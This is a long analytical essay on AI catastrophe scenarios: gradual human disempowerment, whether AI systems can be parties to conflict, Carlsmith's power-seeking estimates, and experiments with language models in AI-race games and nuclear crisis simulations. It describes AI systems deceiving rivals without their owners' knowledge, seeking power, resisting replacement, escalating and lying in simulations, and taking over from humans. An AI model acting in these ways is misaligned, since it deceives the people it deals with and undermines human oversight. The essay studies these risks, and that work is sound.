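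Culture has depended on people to create and pass on ideas, so a belief that killed its followers or left them unable to work tended to disappear with them. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) criticises the argument as a whole but accepts that AI would remove this limit. AI systems could keep producing and spreading an ideology that was ruinous for people.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to do the work of soldiers and officials could ignore its citizens and still function. Some oil-rich states are a partial precedent, because rulers who live off oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters, though it also still needs their labour.

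These changes could reinforce one another. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and becomes more profitable. It pays a larger share of the country's taxes, so the government listens when the company asks for looser rules on automation. People who get their news and companionship from AI see the change as normal and object less, and the next company automates sooner. In the past, people who lost influence in one area could often regain it through another, for example by voting for laws that protected workers. That becomes much harder if they are losing influence everywhere at once.

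*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the state and the economy. It argues that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. But Bales judged in 2025 that disinformation campaigns, a related concern, had probably had little effect on election results so far.

People could begin to lose influence well before mass unemployment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams work faster but their results reflect human values less well, economically important work could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs.

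Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well and might no longer be able to claim it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Selection, accumulated damage and overlapping crises

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks compared competition among AI systems to evolution. Evolution needs only variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how much something spreads. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on the most successful old ones, and companies copy whatever works. Hendrycks fears that this process would favour systems that are good at gaining influence and hard to replace, even if nobody designed them that way.

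Selection can transform an economy without anyone changing their mind. Suppose companies run entirely by AI start with 10% of an industry's business and grow by 20% a year, while companies run by people grow by 5%. The AI-run companies will have half the business after about 16 years and 90% after 33, even if no human manager ever chooses to hand over control. But selection favours whatever helps a system spread, so it will favour honesty if customers and regulators can recognise honest AI and reject the rest.

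A society could also collapse suddenly after a long decline. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the second type, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption, weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. People who worry about these present-day harms and people who fear extinction may therefore be worried partly about the same risk.

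Bales explains how the harms could combine into a "polycrisis", in which several crises interact and do more damage than they would separately. AI might increase inequality and cause unrest, spread disinformation that prevents people from agreeing on what is wrong, and wear out the institutions that have to respond. Covid similarly left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else at its peak. The rich might do little because they can protect themselves.

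As an invented example, suppose a country faces four kinds of crisis, each with a 20% chance of happening in a given year, and can handle only two at once. If the crises are independent, the country has about a 3% chance of being overwhelmed that year. If AI doubles the chance of each crisis, that rises to about 18%. Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves aside ways AI could help, such as by strengthening cyber defences.

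### Could owners, voters and AI advisers stop it?

Davidson finds the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* unconvincing. If wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own the companies and the computers. They can use AI to invest their money, and if AI systems somehow earned income, governments could tax it. Owners would also remain the customers for AI-made culture, so they could reject ideas that harmed them. Davidson therefore expects that power will become concentrated in a small group, not that humanity will lose it altogether.

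However, ownership does not guarantee control. Britain collects its taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Investors whose AI handled every decision could likewise have little say over what they own. Property also depends on a state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no income left if the government takes them.

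The comparison with English kings also supports Davidson's view, because the kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded in 1649, and Parliament's supporters drove out James II in 1688. If today's rulers and owners would fight as hard to keep their power, it would not pass quietly to machines.

Davidson's other main objection is that well-aligned AI would warn people. He finds it hard to see how Trump, Xi and the heads of the AI companies could all lose power if each had a truthful adviser more intelligent than any human. They should be able to cooperate, since there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. He guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

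David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition would remain a problem even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. Suppose one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and a rival gives its AI the same goal but adds that people must stay in charge. Each AI does what its owners ask, but the first company will probably grow faster because it has fewer constraints. A truthful adviser could explain this to both companies, but they would still need a common rule to prevent it. The leaders of AI companies and governments have had plenty of warnings about racing, and so far they have agreed on very little.

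Davidson also tries to make the strongest case for a scenario in which everyone loses power, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. People increasingly accept that AI systems may use some resources for their own purposes, and prefer assistants that do not tell them what humanity will lose as a result. Those who want the truth use AI less and start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but not seeking power. Davidson doubts that this would last, because over several years millions of AI systems working on alignment would either fix the problem or turn out to be more dangerous than they had seemed.

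Davidson's objections seem strong against the idea that every human would lose power while AI stayed well aligned, but they are weaker against a catastrophe, which requires only a lasting loss of *most* people's power over their future. He himself thinks that markets and cultural change could take power from most people without anyone deliberately seizing it. Voters might prevent this by taxing capital and sharing the income, but they would have to do so while the government still needed their support.

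Handing decisions to AI could also be good for people. Davidson points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI might serve their interests better. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. An airline passenger, for example, does not fly the plane but can choose whether to fly and where to go.

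Davidson also doesn't see the problem as urgent, because people would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to respond. But they might act too late. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once the world has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, people may have no alternative to them. The AI workers could also stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

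### Past automation and organised resistance

Machines have replaced human labour for centuries without taking control away from people. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2% are today, but most people found other work. Machines made workers more productive and created new jobs, such as IT support for computers. These jobs also gave people new ways to bargain with employers and governments.

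AI might be different because it could also learn the new jobs. Past experience is reassuring only while people can do some valuable work better or more cheaply than machines. It also shows that the transition can be painful even if wages eventually recover.

People have often resisted such changes. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat society as passive. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who lose from it. He also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because countries with different institutions will adopt AI differently.

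This is a good objection to the prediction of a smooth decline, but it does not show that people would win. The Luddites' machine-breaking had little lasting effect. The writers had more influence because studios needed them, but a strike by people whom AI could fully replace would cost their employers little. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. Resistance would therefore work best early, while employers and governments still depended on human labour. The conflict that Jedlička predicts could itself be violent, so it might lead to catastrophe by a different route.

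### What would show that it was under way?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Evidence for this scenario would have to address both conditions. Rising use of AI would not be enough evidence, since people could be delegating tasks and still getting what they want.

The clearest economic sign would be companies that removed human approval and consistently took business from those that kept it, even where customers preferred human judgement. A falling share of income from wages would fit the scenario, but it would also fit Davidson's prediction that owners will prosper. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether owners could still change what their companies did. They could also measure how much of the economy's output went to other automated companies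 without benefiting a person.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments would get more of their revenue from a few AI companies and become less likely to adopt policies that most voters supported. Cultural change would be harder to interpret, because people also change their values for good reasons. It would be more worrying if AI-made media changed people's views in ways they rejected once they understood how it had happened. The spiral that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also require these trends to reinforce one another. If laws, elections or strikes kept correcting the economy, their argument would look much weaker.

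The most direct test would be to try taking decisions back from AI. If a hospital could return a task to its doctors without too much expense or disruption, people would still control that task. If many institutions tried and failed, because nobody had the skills any longer or because competitors would drive them out of business, the scenario would probably be well advanced. AI research is a good place to start, since companies already delegate some of it to their own models. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research is a small test of whether a company can still hold back when its rivals do not.

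## Can an AI system be a party to a conflict, or only a tool in one?

In most of the scenarios so far, the conflicting interests belonged to people, companies and states, which competed over AI or used it to fight each other. Whether an AI system could also be a party in its own right depends partly on facts, such as how far ahead today's systems plan, and partly on what "agent" means.

A chemical agent causes an effect, an estate agent acts for a client, and philosophers usually call something an agent if it acts for goals. An AI system could have any of three similar roles in a conflict:

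- It could be a cause of harm, as a drought can help to cause a war.
- It could be an instrument of a principal, the person or organisation it acts for.
- It could be a party, with a stake in the outcome and choices of its own.

The roles of party and tool can overlap. A saleswoman who negotiates for her employer is the company's instrument, but she also wants her commission. Likewise, an AI system that works for somebody may also be a party. Calling a product an "agent" doesn't show that it is one, because, as *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) points out, people now use the word for many programs that simply connect a language model to tools or data.

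### A purchasing system that misleads its rival

Suppose two furniture makers, Hart and Lowe, use AI systems to buy timber on the same online marketplace. Hart tells its system to reduce the cost of timber. The system learns that Lowe's system watches other buyers' requests and stocks up on any wood that seems about to run short. Hart's system then asks a dozen sawmills to quote for large amounts of ash, which Hart does not need, and lets the quotes lapse. Nobody at Hart suggested this trick or knows about it. Lowe's system spends its budget on ash, the price of oak falls, and Hart's system buys oak.

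Hart's system caused Lowe's loss. It was also Hart's tool, since it did the job Hart gave it, though by a method Hart did not choose. It is harder to say whether the system was a party to the conflict.

### What does a party need?

People in a conflict usually have goals, expectations about what the other side will do, a choice of strategies, interests that can suffer, and responsibility for their actions. Something can have some of these features without the others. A chess program aims to win, predicts its opponent's replies and chooses between moves, but losing doesn't harm it. A baby in a custody dispute has important interests at stake but can't choose a strategy.

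Hart's system resembles the chess program. It has a goal, a rough model of Lowe's system and a strategy, so it is a party if those are enough. If a party also needs interests, the system is one only if things can go well or badly for it.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that the best candidates for wellbeing among existing systems are language agents, which are built around a language model and store their beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files written in ordinary language. In a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, language agents living in a simulated town called Smallville observed events, reflected on them and planned what to do next. If wellbeing consists partly of getting what one wants, and a desire recorded in the agent's files is a real desire, then frustrating that desire makes the agent worse off.

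The second "if" is the weak point. Hart could change the system's goal from "buy oak cheaply" to "buy oak quickly" in a few seconds, and the system would pursue the new goal just as well. A person's desires change too, but other people can't rewrite them at will.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, set a much higher standard for what they call a "subject", an AI with full moral status. They begin with three conditions from the AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward: agency, self-awareness, and a theory of mind (an understanding that others have beliefs and intentions). They add independent thought, the ability to develop its own norms, a continuous identity, and direct knowledge of its own mental states. Outsiders cannot verify the last condition, so Mossakowski and Grass suggest looking for indirect signs,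 such as how a system handles moral dilemmas that its training did not cover.

Hart's system would probably fail most of these tests. But an AI might not need to pass them all to be a party for some purposes. Mossakowski and Grass describe a proposal by Leibo and colleagues to divide personhood into separate rights and duties. An AI could then sign contracts and face sanctions without having a right not to be shut down.

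### Beliefs, desires and intentions

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reason for an action is a desire and a belief that together cause it. For example, a man takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are a separate kind of mental state from desires and beliefs. People can want two incompatible things, but an intention settles what they will do until they find a reason to reconsider. It also leads to further intentions, as when someone who intends to fly to Rome decides to renew her passport.

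By this account, Hart's system is an agent if something inside it functions as each of the three states. For example, it might store the information that Lowe's system reacts to requests, along with a target for timber costs and a purchasing plan that it follows until conditions change.

The states also have to cause the action in the right way. Suppose the requests for ash had crashed Lowe's software, so that Lowe could not bid for oak. Hart's system would still have got cheap oak because of its goal and its plan, but it would not have tricked anyone. Philosophers have not found a general rule that excludes such accidents.

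If this account is right, engineers could in principle find out what a system is trying to do by inspecting it before they use it, but they cannot yet do this reliably with a large neural network. Reading a model's files and written reasoning helps, though the model may act on something it has not written down.

### Is goal-directed behaviour enough?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as though it had them. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to take her queen than by studying its electronics.

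The best argument for this view is that it helps people in a conflict predict what an AI system will do. If Lowe's manager assumes that Hart's system wants cheap oak and that it knows how her own system reacts, she can predict the next bluff and ignore it. She does not have to know whether Hart's system really believes anything.

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has studied how AI could take power from humanity, uses a similar standard. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it makes and carries out plans to achieve its objectives, using a model of the world. Its behaviour only has to be close enough to this for the same predictions to work, even if it doesn't think as people do. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't. Writing a business plan on request doesn't by itself qualify a language model, because the model isn't using the plan to achieve anything.

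Carlsmith also asks whether a system has "strategic awareness", a reasonably accurate understanding of what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the world. AlphaGo has none, because it models only the game of Go. Hart's system has little if it models only the timber market. It would have more if it could predict the effects of getting a larger budget, or of Hart's managers trying to switch it off, and used those predictions in its plans.

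These two properties matter because power is useful for many different goals. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to corner the timber market can both do more if they stay switched on and have money and computers. This argument is weaker for small goals, because a system that only has to fill a warehouse by Friday gains little from controlling next year's timber supply.

In 2021 Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

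| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| **By 2070, developers can afford to build highly capable systems that plan and have strategic awareness** | 65% |
| **They have strong incentives to do so** | 80% |
| **Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not** | 40% |
| **Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage** | 65% |
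| **They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity** | 40% |
| **This is an existential catastrophe** | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Someone who is certain of the first step would get about 8% from the same numbers. Someone who thinks AI will always be a tool rejects one of the first two steps, so their estimate for this kind of catastrophe would be close to zero. A war between states or a coup by people who use AI would still be a danger.

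### Agency in degrees

A yes-or-no answer leaves out differences that matter in a conflict. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung proposes judging a system's agency on five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some ways and less in others.

| Dimension | What it involves | Hart's system |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | Seeking certain outcomes in many different situations | Seeks cheap timber as prices and rivals change |
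| **Autonomy** | Acting without a prompt and learning how to behave | Trades all day and discovered the bluff itself |
| **Efficacy** | Affecting the world without someone else's help | Places real orders, but people deliver the wood |
| **Planning** | Taking steps that pay off only later | Requests ash now to buy oak next week |
| **Intentionality** | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | Never considers whether saving money justifies a bluff |

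Even bacteria have a little of the first three, because they move away from harmful substances without anyone's help. The last is much more demanding. Dung suggests that a system could act for reasons without being conscious, but accepts that this is controversial.

Dung also separates two ways of pursuing a goal. In goal-directed control, a system works out the value of possible outcomes before it acts. Suppose oak will cost Hart $100,000 if its system buys honestly. The bluff costs $1,000 in fees and has a 70% chance of reducing the price to $80,000. The expected cost with the bluff is then

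$1,000 + 0.7 × $80,000 + 0.3 × $100,000 = $87,000,

so the system bluffs. In habitual control, it has only learned that requests for ash tend to come before cheap oak, and it repeats what worked.

Lowe could test whether the bluffing system is goal-directed or habitual by announcing that its own system now ignores requests. A goal-directed system that understood the announcement would stop bluffing at once, while a habitual one would continue until the bluff had failed several times. The goal-directed system is the more dangerous opponent because it can also invent tricks it has never tried.

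Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a similar set of seven capacities and call even a robot vacuum cleaner a limited kind of agent. They point out that people still set most of the final goals of AI agents, while the systems choose intermediate goals and plans. A passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go but not when to brake. Likewise, Hart chose the goal of cheaper timber, and its system chose to mislead Lowe. A company cannot easily remove a system's freedom to choose intermediate steps, because it bought the system to spare its staff from working out every step.

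### Neither a tool nor a full agent

Barnaby Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that today's AI is dangerous partly because it is neither a party to a conflict nor only a tool. His main example is a system that recommends videos to keep people watching. It is good at pursuing its goal, learning about users and adapting to them, but it has no body, cannot reflect on its goals and acts only when a user opens the site.

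People recognise agents mainly by their bodies, movement and consistent behaviour over time. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another path, but she may spend an evening watching videos without noticing that something is working against her plan to go to bed early.

Crook calls one system "adversarial" towards another if the first behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on the second acting against its own considered goals. The first system need not understand those goals or mean any harm. Hart's system fits this definition if we treat Lowe as having goals, because the bluff works only if Lowe buys wood it does not need. Lowe's managers might have been suspicious of a human buyer who asked for so much ash, but they saw only a few lines in a database.

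The comparison fits conversational AI systems less well. They seem much more like people than a list of videos does, so users may see too much agency in them rather than too little. Either mistake can make it easier for a system to mislead someone.

### Companies and states are agents too

A company makes plans, signs contracts and fights lawsuits, though it has no brain of its own and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on them.

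One of their reasons is that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose Hart's three directors agree that they should buy Lowe only if the price is right and Hart could manage the business.

| | Is the price right? | Could Hart manage it? | Should Hart buy Lowe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First director** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Second director** | Yes | No | No |
| **Third director** | No | Yes | No |
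| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes separately on all three questions, its answers contradict each other. If it votes only on the first two and derives the third answer from them, Hart buys Lowe against the wishes of most of its directors. To be consistent, Hart must take a position that most of its directors reject on at least one question. Its decisions therefore depend on its procedures as well as on its directors' opinions.

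If companies and states can be parties to a conflict, a party doesn't need a human mind, but that doesn't prove that AI systems qualify. A company consists of people who understand what it does, can feel ashamed of it and may go to prison for it, whereas Hart's system has no such members. This is a good reason to hesitate before giving the system rights or blaming it, but it doesn't show that the system cannot plan.

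Under group agency, Hart's purchasing system might also count as part of Hart, much as a purchasing department would. Hart would then be the party that misled Lowe, even though none of its staff knew about the bluff.

### The case for calling AI a tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people can keep control of very capable AI. They think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people have always gained it through tools. Modern humans, for example, can change the climate, though they differ little biologically from their distant ancestors.

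In this view, a company can use a highly capable system without giving it much power. It can limit what the system may access, audit its work, and install a cut-off that stops it when something unusual happens. Hart could set a spending limit and investigate any request for a large quote that did not lead to an order. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either approve decisions without checking them or slow the company down until a less careful rival overtook it.

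They also expect companies to test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and think developers have an advantage because they can examine the system from the inside. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is.

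This argument works best for faults that hurt the system's owner. Hart's system would pass its early tests because bluffing saves Hart money. Lowe bears the cost, so Hart has little reason to look for the problem unless the law makes it pay. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to make companies bear such costs, but they deliberately leave out military AI, where no regulator has authority over the rivals.

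Their optimism also depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. That was easier to believe in April 2025 than now, when developers delegate some of their own research to models. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Companies now sell assistants for many everyday tasks, so the remaining disagreement is over how well those assistants work.

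### A catastrophe in which humans supply the agency

An AI system can be dangerous even if it is only a tool. For example, a state intelligence agency might have a system that is better than any human at hacking, persuasion and analysis but never sets its own goals. Officers would decide which government to attack, when to hide and how to respond if someone noticed, and the system would carry out each step. Together they could take over a country or destroy it.

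The Stuxnet attack on Iran worked in a similar way on a much smaller scale. People chose the target and planned the operation over several years, and the worm carried it out.

A catastrophe of this kind requires less of AI than the one Carlsmith describes, so it could happen sooner. Methods that stop an AI from developing its own goals would not prevent such a catastrophe, so people would also need to limit who can use the most dangerous systems and watch for attempts to misuse them.

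One objection is that the officers and their system form a single agent. Together they have great ability, make plans and understand power, which are all the features in Carlsmith's account. That seems right, and it fits the idea that an organisation can be an agent. But the two cases still differ in practice, because police can arrest the officers and investigators can look for the messages in which they give instructions.

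The officers also limit how much the system can do. If each strategic decision takes ten minutes, one officer can make 48 in an eight-hour day, so 1,000 copies of the system that each need one decision a day would need about 21 officers. This limit disappears as the system needs less guidance. If each copy needs a decision only once a month, one officer could direct them all. At that point the officer supplies little more than the goal, and little difference remains between the two kinds of catastrophe.

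### Could developers leave the agency out?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency is the main source of danger and that developers should build powerful AI without it. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

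They think it could help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and assist research into how to build superintelligence safely.

Even a system that only answers questions could influence events. A forecast that a candidate will win an election might help her win, so a system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers. They would also ask it to predict events in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no influence. The system would keep no memory between questions, so it would find it harder to pursue a hidden plan.

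A Scientist AI checking Hart's purchasing system would estimate the probability that a request for ash would deceive another buyer, and block the request if that probability were above a limit. But Hart, which profits from the deception, would set the limit. The limit would also have to be very low for a system that acts often. If Hart allowed actions with a 1% chance of serious harm, it should expect about ten of every 1,000 such actions to cause serious harm.

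A person could also use a Scientist AI as part of an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which purchase would save the most money and then make that purchase. The combination would pursue a goal even though the Scientist AI only answered questions. Restricting who could connect it to other software would help, but the restriction would have to last.

The proposal may also make AI systems less capable. Chai and Railton argue that agents become more intelligent by acting and learning from the results. AlphaZero, for example, became a champion at chess and Go by playing against itself. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can use its own uncertainty to design good experiments without being an agent. If they are wrong, a company that gave up agents would fall behind, and only a common rule would keep its rivals from using them.

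### Who answers for the harm?

Some critics worry that talk of AI agents helps companies avoid blame. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that what looks like agency in language models may be mimicry, and warns that describing software in human terms can lead to misplaced trust and unclear accountability.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. When he brought a claim, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that idea in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate him.

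Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models cannot be responsible for anything. On this view, a responsible agent must be able to treat an action as its own and answer for it, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading means something only to its users.

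Keshet puts language models in the same class as the thermometer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one. Suppose this process gave Hart's system a 70% chance of requesting ash and a 30% chance of placing an honest order. In Keshet's view, the random pick would no more be a choice than a roll of dice, so responsibility stays with designers, users and institutions.

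The randomness argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the system lacks reasons for making one option more likely than the other. Describing a brain as a set of firing neurons would also leave out choice. Keshet argues more convincingly that models learn words mainly from other words and have little contact with what the words refer to. But this account of training leaves out reinforcement learning, which lets a model learn from its own attempts. A purchasing system trained this way has some contact with the consequences of its actions, though that may still fall well short of taking responsibility.

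Even if an AI could be responsible, its owner could still be to blame. The law makes employers pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, even though employees are certainly agents. Hart could be liable for its system's bluff on the same principle.

Cases are harder when nobody seems to be at fault. Hart's managers gave a reasonable instruction, the developer could not have foreseen the trick, and the system may be incapable of responsibility. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that an organised group can be responsible for harm even when its members' shares of the blame do not add up to all of it. Hart could then be to blame as a company, although no one in it did anything seriously wrong.

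List has also proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to be liable for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that nobody yet knows how to meet the first condition, and that regulators can check an AI's quality in other ways. It also argues that a group's agreement to accept liability can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only where there is already an independent reason to hold that group responsible.

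### Which disagreements change the forecast?

If two copies of Hart's system always behaved the same way, but one had real beliefs and the other only seemed to, Lowe would lose the same amount of money to either. Two such systems would also do the same harm if they took control of an army. Whether a machine is conscious, or whether its words mean anything to it, therefore matters to the chance of catastrophe only if the answer helps to predict behaviour.

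Whether AI systems have interests of their own affects what people owe them. It could also affect the forecast indirectly, because a system with something to gain or lose might respond to threats and offers.

The forecast depends much more on how far a system's goals extend beyond its task, how well it understands power, and how much help it needs from people than on how we define agency. Researchers can investigate all three without agreeing on a definition. If Hart's system starts looking for ways to stop its managers from replacing it, it becomes a problem for them as well as for Lowe.

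Some forecasts would barely change if AI had no agency. The intelligence agency could still seize power with a perfectly obedient system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes scenarios in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause.

Disputes about blame can also change the forecast, because the prospect of paying for harm affects what companies build. The bluff reduced Hart's expected costs by $13,000. If there were a 10% chance that Hart would have to pay a $200,000 fine, its expected costs would rise by $20,000 and the bluff would no longer be worthwhile. But the fine deters bluffing only if Hart has to pay it and makes its system take it into account. If Hart could shift the blame to the system, which owns nothing and couldn't pay, Hart could let it go on bluffing.

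## How do AI systems behave when interests conflict?

Researchers have watched AI systems compete in games and simulations where each system acts for a different principal, such as a company or a state. Since 2026, there have also been real incidents of AI systems acting against their own principal's wishes.

Alarming behaviour in either setting has four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. The system may have a goal of its own, or it may persist too hard with a task it was given. It may be imitating how people behave in the text it learned from. Or the test may produce the behaviour, for instance through confusing instructions.

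### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. The timber buyers from the previous section can illustrate each of them:

- In miscoordination, systems with the same goal get in each other's way. Two of Hart's systems each buy a full year's supply of oak because neither knows about the other.
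- In conflict, systems with different goals fail to cooperate. Hart's and Lowe's systems bid against each other until both companies pay more than they had to.
- In collusion, systems cooperate where people want them to compete. The two systems stop bidding against each other, and the sawmills get less for their wood.

Hammond and colleagues, like Duvenaud, point out that aligning each system with its principal does not prevent conflict between principals who want different things. They also warn that a group of systems can have abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. Developers could miss these because they mostly test systems one at a time.

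### Language models in an AI race game

In August 2026, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play a game about AI development that people had already played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

In each round of the race, two players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves a player forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves a player forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival does. The race lasts nine rounds on average, but the players don't know when it will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them.

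The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development. In a nine-round race against a rival that always develops safely, a player can expect these points:

| Maximum risk | Always safe | One unsafe round | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 109 |
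| **60%** | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| **90%** | 59 | 99 | 12 |

A single unsafe round is enough to win, so a player benefits from taking one even at the highest risk. But if both players take one, neither gets ahead, and at the highest risk each can expect 54 points instead of 59.

Seven models played against copies of themselves. Their choices in the first five rounds differed widely:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
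|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73% to 83% |

Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People's choices differed little between 60% and 90% risk, and they responded more to their rival's last move.

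People also varied more than Claude Opus 5. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. This is expected, because the 340 people were different players and the 60 Claude Opus 5 records all come from one model. But it would matter if rival companies handed their decisions to the same model, because they would all acquire its habits at once.

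The results give little reason to think that the models had goals of their own. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, tested before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. How hard an AI system races may therefore depend mostly on what its principal tells it.

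Some of the behaviour may also come from misunderstanding the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race. The seven may have understood the game better.

The game is also a limited test of collective action. The players could not talk to each other, so they could not agree on restraint. The setback affects only the winner, so the results don't show whether a model would risk a disaster for everyone.

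### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had language models lead rival nuclear powers through a simulated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack. Each side also announced what it intended to do, and could lie.

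No model chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure; at most, models reduced the level of violence. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. Conflicts sped up when both sides had credible reputations, though deterrence is supposed to work better when threats are believable.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. It seemed passive when it had plenty of time, but was willing to use nuclear weapons when time was running out and it was about to lose. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

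Nobody told the models to deceive, so Payne calls their deception spontaneous. But deception was an obvious option, because the models had to choose a public announcement and a private action separately. Payne also assigned the roles that gave the models their aims. They had probably learned from many books and articles about bluffing and escalation, so imitation could explain much of what they did. A general who relied on such a model for advice would face the same danger whatever the explanation.

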